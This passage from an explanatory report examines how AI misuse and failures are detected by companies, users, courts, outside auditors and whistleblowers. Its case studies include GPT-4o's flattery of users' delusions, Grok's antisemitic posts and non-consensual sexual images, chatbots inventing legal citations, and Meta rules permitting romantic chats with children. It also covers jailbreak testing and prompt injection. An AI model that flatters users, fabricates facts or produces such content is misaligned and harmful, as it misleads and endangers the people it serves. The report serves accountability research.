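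After the killings, OpenAI loosened its criteria so that it can refer a user to the police even if the user has not named a target, a method and a time. It set up a direct contact for the Canadian police and said that specialists in mental health and behaviour would help assess difficult cases. It also promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, as this one had. To judge whether the new threshold is right, outsiders would need to know how many users OpenAI refers and how many of them the police consider dangerous.

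### What the company cannot see

An AI company's ban does not affect models that run on other people's computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system kept working because it runs on local models. The user who planned the campaign against Takaichi also described operations that relied on downloadable Chinese models. OpenAI knew about those operations only because the user had asked ChatGPT to edit reports on them.

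Some traffic on the company's own servers is almost as hard to monitor. Some business customers have agreements that prevent the company from keeping their conversations, and the platform in the chikungunya case used such a service to hide what its users wrote. Other attackers steal API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. One hacker who targeted European political parties used stolen keys for a month, which mixed the attacks in with the owners' traffic.

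Even complete logs may contain no sign of harm. The instructions for the dating-app personas looked like ordinary role-play, and the payments happened elsewhere. A Moscow purchasing manager who was evading European export controls asked for price quotes and supplier lists, none of which looked suspicious alone. In another Cambodian scam, the scammers posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money, and OpenAI could not verify the losses. The FBI issued a public warning about this scam, as did at least one law firm that the scammers had impersonated. Victims would have known far more about the damage than the chatbot's logs could show.

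Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor.

Company monitoring is weakest when the company's own managers are responsible for the problem. All 46 cases in the table concern outsiders who misused a model. Management oversees the software and staff that found them, and it can close an investigation or keep its result private. Outsiders have little chance of catching problems that management is responsible for, especially in models that a company uses only internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that these systems are the least transparent to other researchers. That leaves mainly employees to report such problems, as xAI workers did when they told journalists about abuse material they had come across in their work.

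Even managers who have done nothing wrong may prefer not to publish misuse cases. Publishing a case means admitting that the product helped a criminal, and a company that publishes many cases can look more dangerous than a rival that publishes none. OpenAI and Anthropic still publish cases, including some that embarrass them. Anthropic acknowledged that in one of its Chinese surveillance cases, Claude had complied across many sessions without any intervention. But both companies choose which cases to publish and when. If another company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its customers behave well or it has barely looked for misuse.

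## Users, victims and bystanders

People outside an AI company can see the answer on their own screen, an altered photograph of themselves or a change in their child, but they can't read the company's logs. In the 2026 agent incidents, Hugging Face and the moderator of the German wiki noticed intruders but didn't know whose agents they were.

Users also far outnumber testers. Suppose a fault appears in one conversation in 100,000. A company that tests 1,000 conversations before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each has one conversation in a week, about 5,000 will encounter the fault. Even if only one in 1,000 of them complains, the company will receive about five complaints, though it will still have to find them among all the others.

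Having many victims doesn't make a hiring tool's bias easier to notice, because each rejection looks normal by itself. If 200 men and 200 equally qualified women applied for jobs, a biased tool might pass 80 of the men and 60 of the women. At the men's pass rate, it would have rejected 120 women instead of 140, so even a rejected woman who learned of the bias couldn't tell whether she would otherwise have got an interview. Comparing results with friends would hardly help, because among 20 men and 20 women, the same bias would mean about eight passes against six, which could easily be chance.

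### ChatGPT's flattery

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users quickly complained that it flattered them. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot praised almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. By then, Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem, so OpenAI would have found it hard to ignore.

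OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users' approval. It has since promised to let such doubts block a release, and to have volunteers try some updates early and comment on them directly.

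The trial users may have missed the problem because a compliment is pleasant the first time. After several days, and after comparing other people's screenshots, users could easily see that the chatbot praised everybody. The people at greatest risk were probably the least likely to report the problem, since someone whose delusion a chatbot has just confirmed has little reason to think the chatbot is faulty.

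### Grok's public posts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users from a public account on the social network X, so anyone can spot faults in other people's conversations with it. On 8 July 2025, the account praised Hitler and linked Jewish surnames to political extremism. DW reported that X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, complained. By that evening, xAI was deleting posts. Screenshots preserved some of them, so PolitiFact could still quote them.

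According to CBS News, several users also pointed out to Grok that it had misidentified a person it was attacking and seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts. Grok's replies conceded the error several times and then repeated the claim, sometimes in the same conversation. Correcting a chatbot doesn't necessarily alert anyone at the company, though it may feel like reporting a fault.

Users could document Grok's posts but not explain them. On 12 July, xAI blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and had made Grok more likely to echo extremist posts. But Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) quotes an antisemitic trope about Hollywood studios that Grok posted on 5 July, before that update. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* (2025) notes that neither X nor xAI had said whether Grok had any earlier safeguards against hate speech.

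Six months later, Grok's victims were people whose photographs it altered. Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day, she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and the altered pictures soon circulated. When she protested on X, copycats asked for more explicit ones, according to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026).

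Later that month, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, or about 0.5%, which implies roughly 23,000 in total.

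X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, and on 14 January it said that Grok's public account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. OpenAI had withdrawn its flattering model within a week. X took longer even though victims and reporters had seen the pictures by 2 January, and campaigners had warned xAI the previous August that its image generator could easily become a tool for undressing people. The company may have felt little urgency, since Musk was joking about the pictures and X's head of product announced record engagement on 6 January.

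Under the new limits, Grok's app and website still let users make sexual images in private, without notifying the person pictured. Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January with photographs of themselves and one another. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters' finding that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented.

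### Conversations that families found later

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character, usually in private. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using one on Character.AI in April 2023. His parents saw him withdraw and took him to a therapist, but they did not know about the chatbot, and months passed before they could connect the change with an AI system. He killed himself in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October over conversations that included romantic role-play and talk of suicide.

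Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His father looked through his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, many of them about suicide. The family's lawsuit, filed that August, alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the company had a warning before his death that his parents did not have. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

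Both companies changed their products after the families sued. Character.AI announced new protections on the day of Garcia's lawsuit, and 13 months later it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The lawsuits also brought press coverage and political pressure, so their legal effect alone is hard to isolate.

Unlike a complaint form, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records. But it depends on a family that can unlock the phone, finds the conversations still there and can bear to make them public. The case can also end before the records come out. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will hear the evidence in those cases.

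### Invented citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers can catch this by looking the cases up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers told a New York court in 2023 that they could not find several cases cited by the other side. ChatGPT had made them up, and the judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing them (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

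Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, collects such cases from around the world. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, up from the 206 that NPR (2025) reported in July 2025. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so his database misses fake citations that the court ignored or never checked. Its coverage is strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

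Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth. At the third quarter's pace, he would have logged about 220 in those 54 days. Some recent decisions have probably not reached the database yet, but the decline began earlier in the year, and Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. He doesn't consider the total large.

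The remaining errors may be harder to spot. In January, the defendants in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyers admitted the next day that they had revised it with an AI tool without checking the citations, and filed a correction. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. An opponent can catch these only by reading the cases, which takes longer than confirming that they exist.

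Courts are unusually good at finding these faults because one side's lawyers are paid to attack the other side's brief, and the judge can order a correction. But Hicks reports that most people who file invented citations have no lawyer. They account for 64% of the 100 British entries in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), though he warns that an entry doesn't prove anyone used AI. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge has to do the checking. Checking also costs money, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's warning that false citations waste the resources of both the court and the opposing party.

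Even when a court finds an AI error in a filing, the company that made the model may not hear about it. The judge can correct the filing, but nobody has to tell the developer. Social Science Space describes an analysis of incidents up to December 2025, and the model was not identified in most of them.

### Where to complain

ChatGPT's users can press a thumbs-down button or contact the company, and X's users can flag a post. Public bodies divide complaints by subject, so a victim has to work out whether an altered photograph is a matter for the police, a data protection authority or a media regulator. In the Grok case, even politicians complained to more than one body. French ministers went to prosecutors and regulators, and a Brazilian lawmaker reported the images to federal prosecutors and the data protection watchdog, according to Fortune (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator opened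 an investigation after complaints from the public.

British law requires platforms such as X to make illegal content easy to report and to act appropriately on complaints, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom also takes complaints about online services itself. But the law covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided in February 2026 that its investigation could not extend to xAI. A victim may therefore have a clear way to report a picture posted on X but not the same picture made in Grok's app.

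Since May 2026, American law has required platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law covers nudity and sexual acts, so it probably doesn't apply to many of the bikini pictures.

There is little evidence about what happens to complaints, and most of it is discouraging. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, says X first told her that the altered images she had reported broke no rules. She says it then promised to stop them, but allowed more and took away her paid subscription. When she sued, xAI countersued, arguing that its terms required her to bring the case in Texas, the Associated Press reported. Another woman says her altered picture stayed visible for three days while she tried to get it removed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake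 Class Suit*.

These are allegations, but organisations that reported other material to X had trouble too. Some told Ofcom (2026) that they could not tell whether anyone at X had received or acted on their reports of suspected terrorist and hate content. X agreed to review such reports faster, and by October it had met its targets. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* reported that Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X took down illegal content. A quick review can still reach the wrong decision, so Ofcom would learn more by having independent reviewers re-examine a random sample of the complaints that X rejects.

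Companies also need enough staff to read the complaints. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

### Noise and manipulation

AI companies can fairly object that user reports are noisy and easy to manipulate. User feedback even helped cause ChatGPT's flattery. During training, several reward signals score the model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

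For example, suppose a frank answer scores 8 points on the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5. Training then favours flattery because the weighting changed, even though the users' ratings did not.

Grok's users also gave xAI some bad advice. When Musk asked them for "divisive facts" in June 2025, their suggestions included Holocaust denial, Axios reported. After Grok's antisemitic posts, Musk said it had been too eager to please and too easy to manipulate. But xAI thanked X's millions of users for helping it find faults quickly, according to ABC News.

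These examples are a good argument against letting users vote on how a model should behave, but a weaker one against complaints, because staff can check a complaint that comes with the conversation attached. They may find that an answer was harmless even if a thousand people coordinated to complain about it, and one accurate complaint can be enough to expose a fault. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. A thumbs-up is less informative because people also like flattery.

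False reports still take up staff time, and a campaign could bury genuine complaints under thousands of copies. Software can group near-identical reports so that staff read each group once. Reading a random sample would also save time, but it would often miss rare faults. If five of 100,000 complaints describe a serious fault, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. Complaints about self-harm or sexual images of children therefore need a separate queue that staff read in full.

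## Outside researchers

A researcher can give an AI system hundreds of chosen inputs and compare the error rates for different groups, which can reveal bias that no single job applicant could recognise. Researchers have also found serious faults by searching published training data and by checking a system's predictions against what later happened. Their success depends on access to the product, the data or the outcomes.

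### Testing a product with prepared inputs

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm behind Face++ offered software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The standard photo collections for testing such software consisted mostly of light-skinned people (80% in one and 86% in another), so a product could score well on them and still fail on darker faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type, and the researchers ran the portraits through all three products.

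| Product | Error rate, everyone | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The African portraits tended to be lower in quality, which could have explained the gap. The researchers therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and whose members of parliament had the widest range of skin types. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

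All three companies released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, and found error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Publicly naming the companies probably helped, but without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, we can't tell whether they had been improving too. The three named companies may also have improved more on portraits of this kind than on ordinary photographs.

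The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had been testing facial recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. According to *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), it therefore missed that some groups were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. Outsiders raised the question, although the institute already had the access and skill to investigate it.

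### Searching published data

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The non-profit group LAION published it for research, and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it. Developers had been pointing out in online forums since April 2023 that the dataset contained some images of child abuse, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Public chats described in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* show that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that this was possible, but nobody had published a measurement of the problem.

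Fortune (2023) reported that a researcher tipped off David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory in September 2023 after noticing suspicious keywords in image captions. Most American institutions may not legally view child sexual abuse material, even to verify it, so Thiel used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes how he also searched for images that closely resembled known ones and had outside organisations check what he found.

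Thiel's team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. That is about one confirmed image for every 5.8 million links in the full list, so a random sample of a million links would probably have contained none.

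LAION withdrew the list at once but complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. LAION (2024) argued that researchers should tell the responsible organisation first, so that it can remove the material before others look for it. The complaint is reasonable, but early notice would have had limited effect, because LAION could not recall copies already downloaded and the images were on other people's websites. The Stanford team had reported the addresses to child-protection organisations, which could try to have the images taken down.

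LAION later compared its list with 16.2 million fingerprints, mostly from those organisations, and removed 2,236 links. It called this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead. But the bound covers only images that the organisations already knew about, since the method cannot find new abuse images. The Stanford researchers thought their own count was probably much too low.

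Thiel could do this work because LAION had published its data. As LAION pointed out, the makers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't search it in the same way. LAION's openness exposed it to a scandal that a more secretive organisation might have avoided.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and prompt treatment can save the patient's life. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when Wong, Otles and colleagues published what they described as the first independent check, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

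Outside researchers compared a sepsis prediction model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so only about 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis.

The Michigan researchers also calculated the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

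Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. One of the researchers explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, but those alerts come too late to be useful.

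Epic replied that the hospital had set a low alert threshold and that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more patients. The threshold also can't explain the 0.63, because the area under the curve covers every possible threshold. Tuning the model to local patients might have helped. Results did differ between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

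Michigan's nurses had noticed part of the problem before the study appeared. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, though the arrival of COVID-19 patients may have made the model worse. The nurses could see false alarms but not missed cases, which produce no alert, so only a search of the records could show how many patients the model had missed.

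Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the original at every site. But when they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model.

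### What stops researchers

The Michigan researchers had their own hospital's records, and Buolamwini and Gebru could use public demonstrations of the products. People who test chatbots usually need an account, which the company can close. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited much of the testing that reveals dangerous faults, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, who contributed to the paper, while he was testing whether its image generator copied existing films and artworks, and he spent hundreds of dollars on new accounts.

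Researchers also worry about lawsuits. American law lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or gets around certain technical protections, but it is unclear how these rules apply to tricking a chatbot. Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues report that such risks lead researchers to choose milder subjects or share findings only with friends. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among people who went ahead with their research, so it probably understates how many gave up.

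A researcher who keeps their account still sees only what the chatbot returns. A refusal might come from the model or from a separate filter, and the company may change either before anyone can repeat the test. Without the company's logs, the researcher can show that a fault exists but not how many users have encountered it.

Testing is expensive too. METR and Redwood used OpenAI's models for free to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but a university group paying the normal price could probably have afforded to analyse far fewer transcripts. Some companies offer researchers free credits, but Longpre and colleagues describe these programmes as underfunded and slow to respond, and say applicants have a strong impression that it helps to know someone at the company.

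### What bug bounties cover

Software companies have long encouraged outsiders to report security flaws. Many run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for such reports. Others publish a disclosure policy that explains how to report a flaw but offers no money. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. Of these companies, 40% ran a bug bounty, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI.

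Those 48 companies treated some kinds of flaw very differently from others. The table counts how often their policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Hidden instructions that hijack a model (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
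| Getting past a model's safeguards (jailbreaking) | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 cases from the AI Incident Database involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the cases, but only 5% of the 264 companies accepted reports of such problems. Few bounties would therefore cover a result like Gender Shades. Skyscanner, a travel search company, is an exception and gives testers an example query for bias.

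The mismatch arises partly because the database relies on news reports and public submissions, which miss many security flaws that companies fix quietly. The companies also have practical reasons for the exclusions. Programmers can often fix a security flaw and confirm that it is gone, but OpenAI says that problems with a model's behaviour usually can't be fixed directly and need substantial research. Paying for every wrong answer would also be too expensive. Companies can still accept reports without paying for them. OpenAI and seven others in the study exclude AI problems from their bounties but provide another place to report them.

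### Safe harbour and shared reports

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would not sue anyone who tests its systems in good faith and follows published rules. The researcher would have to report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake.

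The value of both promises depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision to themselves, so researchers with embarrassing findings had little assurance of protection. Longpre and colleagues want researchers to be able to defend their work in court, and want universities or other independent bodies to help decide who gets access and to review suspensions. But no company can promise immunity from criminal law. Someone who tests whether an image generator will produce child abuse material may commit a crime if it does, so governments would have to protect that kind of test.

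Researchers have also called for a shared system for reporting flaws, with standard forms and a way to pass reports between companies. Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text on a web page can hijack a travel app's chatbot. The chatbot may run on another company's model, which fifty other apps may also use. If the researcher tells only the travel company, the other fifty apps may stay vulnerable. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers forward such reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which model they use.

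Vetted access to data would help with the missing logs. An outside body would approve a project, and the researcher would then study records too sensitive to publish. Researchers have studied Meta's social media data this way, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Chatbot conversations can be more private than social media posts, so the researcher might have to work on the company's computers and take away only totals.

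Companies and governments have adopted parts of these proposals:

- OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft by Longpre and colleagues, although its exact scope remained unclear.
- By August 2025, about two-thirds of the 48 policies that mentioned AI contained some kind of safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the other policies. Anthropic had also extended its bug bounty to cover ways around its models' safeguards.
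- The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on bias.
- The EU's Digital Services Act provides for researchers' access to data from large online platforms. Raji and colleagues criticised it for restricting this to academics.
- In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave METR access to internal transcripts, but the companies chose the reviewer and agreed the terms.

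### Whether wider access helps attackers

Companies have a good reason to ban people who try to get past their safeguards, because attackers do the same thing. Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal safe harbour would protect only people who obey the law and the disclosure rules, so a criminal would gain nothing from it. This seems right, since a fraud ring that already risks prison is unlikely to care about a lawsuit over terms of service.

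The technical safe harbour is riskier, because an account that the company hesitates to suspend would be useful to an attacker. The spies who used Claude in September 2025 claimed to be testing a client's defences, so a company can't rely on what users say about themselves. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and other trusted bodies vet researchers in advance and take responsibility if those researchers misuse their accounts. That would exclude most impostors, but also some capable researchers without an institution. The company could still monitor approved accounts and keep its strictest limits on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons.

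Publishing a flaw can also teach attackers how to use it. Ninety days is often enough to repair ordinary software, but a fault in a model may last much longer. Researchers can reduce the danger by publishing the error rate and the kind of fault while giving the exact method only to the company. Other researchers then can't check the result as easily, which is another reason to have an independent body that can hold the details.

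### Evaluators whom the company invites

Outside testers invited by a company may receive internal records, early versions of a model and staff briefings. Independent researchers get none of this, but they can choose their own questions and publish their answers. The 2026 agent incidents showed the advantages of both arrangements. Independent researchers found the German wiki, and METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning.

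An invited evaluator has a conflict of interest if the company chooses the evaluator, pays for the work or controls what is published. The evaluator may also want to be invited again, which was Krueger's concern about METR. Even when the work is sound, the company may use it misleadingly. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which claimed 100% accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties group's testing method. That result did not address the main complaint against Clearview, which was about how it had collected people's faces.

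Independent researchers have their own interests, since a surprising fault is easier to publish than a finding that a product works. They may also have ties to the industry. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when she tested Microsoft's product, though the paper reported its error rates beside its competitors'. Readers can allow for such interests more easily when the method is public and others can repeat the test. Outsiders can seldom repeat an invited review because they can't see the same records.

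Raji and colleagues recommend that the company under review should not choose or pay its evaluator. A foundation or public body could do both, while the company supplied the records and could remove only security secrets and personal data. The evaluator would then have much less reason to please the company, but the company could still refuse to take part unless a law required it to.

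## Employees and journalists

A company can refuse an outside evaluator, but its employees already know much of what the evaluator would ask, including which warnings reached management and what management did about them. Outsiders usually learn this when an employee talks to a reporter. For example, anyone could read the agents' messages on the German wiki, but Reuters needed confidential sources to report that attempts to investigate more widely had met resistance inside OpenAI.

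### Thirty whistleblowers from other fields

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) looked for patterns in how insiders have exposed wrongdoing. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy.

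At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four-fifths of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. Half of the 30 first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 25 had done so by their last report. Between 17 and 20 of the 30 (57% to 67%) suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four received death threats. The retaliation count is a range because the public record of some cases was unclear.

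Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 13 of the whistleblowers, at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 14 risked losing the respect of people around them. A law against dismissal doesn't help much with the last two problems. An employee who expects a regulator to ignore her report has little reason to take even a small risk.

The lists contain only famous cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded. They would leave out someone whose manager quietly fixed the problem, so the real share of first reports that stay inside the organisation is probably higher than half. The retaliation figure could be wrong in either direction. Cases in which an employee was sacked make better stories, which could push the figure up, but employees silenced early would never have become famous, which could push it down. The sample is also small, so even without bias,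 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate between about 39% and 73%.

### Sixteen anonymous cases from AI companies

*Anonymous Sources*, by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), summarises 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which unnamed insiders gave information about AI companies, usually to the press. AIWI, a non-profit that advises such insiders, presents all 16 as related to AI safety, but fewer than a third are mainly about AI misuse or failure.

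| Main subject | Cases | What the insiders described |
|---|---|---|
| AI misuse or failure | 5 | Meta's chatbot rules on children; requests for abuse images at xAI; Grok's sexualised images; Grok's extremist posts; US officials' alleged use of Grok to monitor government staff |
| Safety staff and testing | 2 | OpenAI's shorter safety tests; the end of its Mission Alignment team |
| Business and management | 4 | Delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres; founders leaving xAI; problems with Meta's Llama 4; Sam Altman's dealings with OpenAI's board |
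| Military contracts | 2 | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic; its contract with xAI |
| Treatment of critics and research | 3 | OpenAI's search for leakers, its subpoenas to non-profits and its handling of economic research |

Some cases would fit in more than one row. The two about safety staff and testing could matter a great deal, since eight people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had cut some safety evaluations from months to days. But they concern precautions rather than a particular incident. Of the five cases about misuse or failure, four involve xAI's Grok and none involves OpenAI, although OpenAI accounts for seven of the 16 cases overall. AIWI's overview gives six cases for OpenAI and five for xAI, but its list contains seven and six, respectively.

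Even in these five cases, outsiders often noticed the problem before employees did. Users had already seen Grok's extremist posts, and women had found altered photographs of themselves. The insiders supplied information about management. Former X and xAI employees told *The Washington Post* that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the company's tools could produce child abuse material. A victim who finds a picture can't show that someone at the company predicted it and was overruled.

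AIWI also says that its anonymous cases from one year outnumber the named cases it has documented from almost a decade. We can't conclude from this that anonymity has become more common, because AIWI has so far published only 22 of the more than 70 cases it identified, and it chose which to write up first. Six of the 22 are named. Only four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, but an anonymous source is less likely to end up on a list of famous people.

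### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. AIWI says Reuters got the document from an anonymous employee. The rules allowed a chatbot to have romantic or sensual conversations with a child, though they prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. In one sample answer classed as acceptable, the chatbot admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Meta's lawyers, engineers and chief ethicist had approved the document.

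Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them. AIWI records that 44 state attorneys general then wrote to AI companies. It also records that the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, began inquiries, and that Meta rewrote its chatbot policies for teenagers.

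Horwitz had covered the same chatbots four months earlier for *The Wall Street Journal*. Reporters there held hundreds of test conversations, some from accounts registered to minors, and found that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play. Meta dismissed the tests as so artificial that they were hypothetical. The rules that an insider leaked made that reply much harder to defend, because they showed that staff had considered romantic conversations with children and allowed them. The tests had not shown that any of the chatbots' behaviour was policy.

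### Requests for abuse images at xAI

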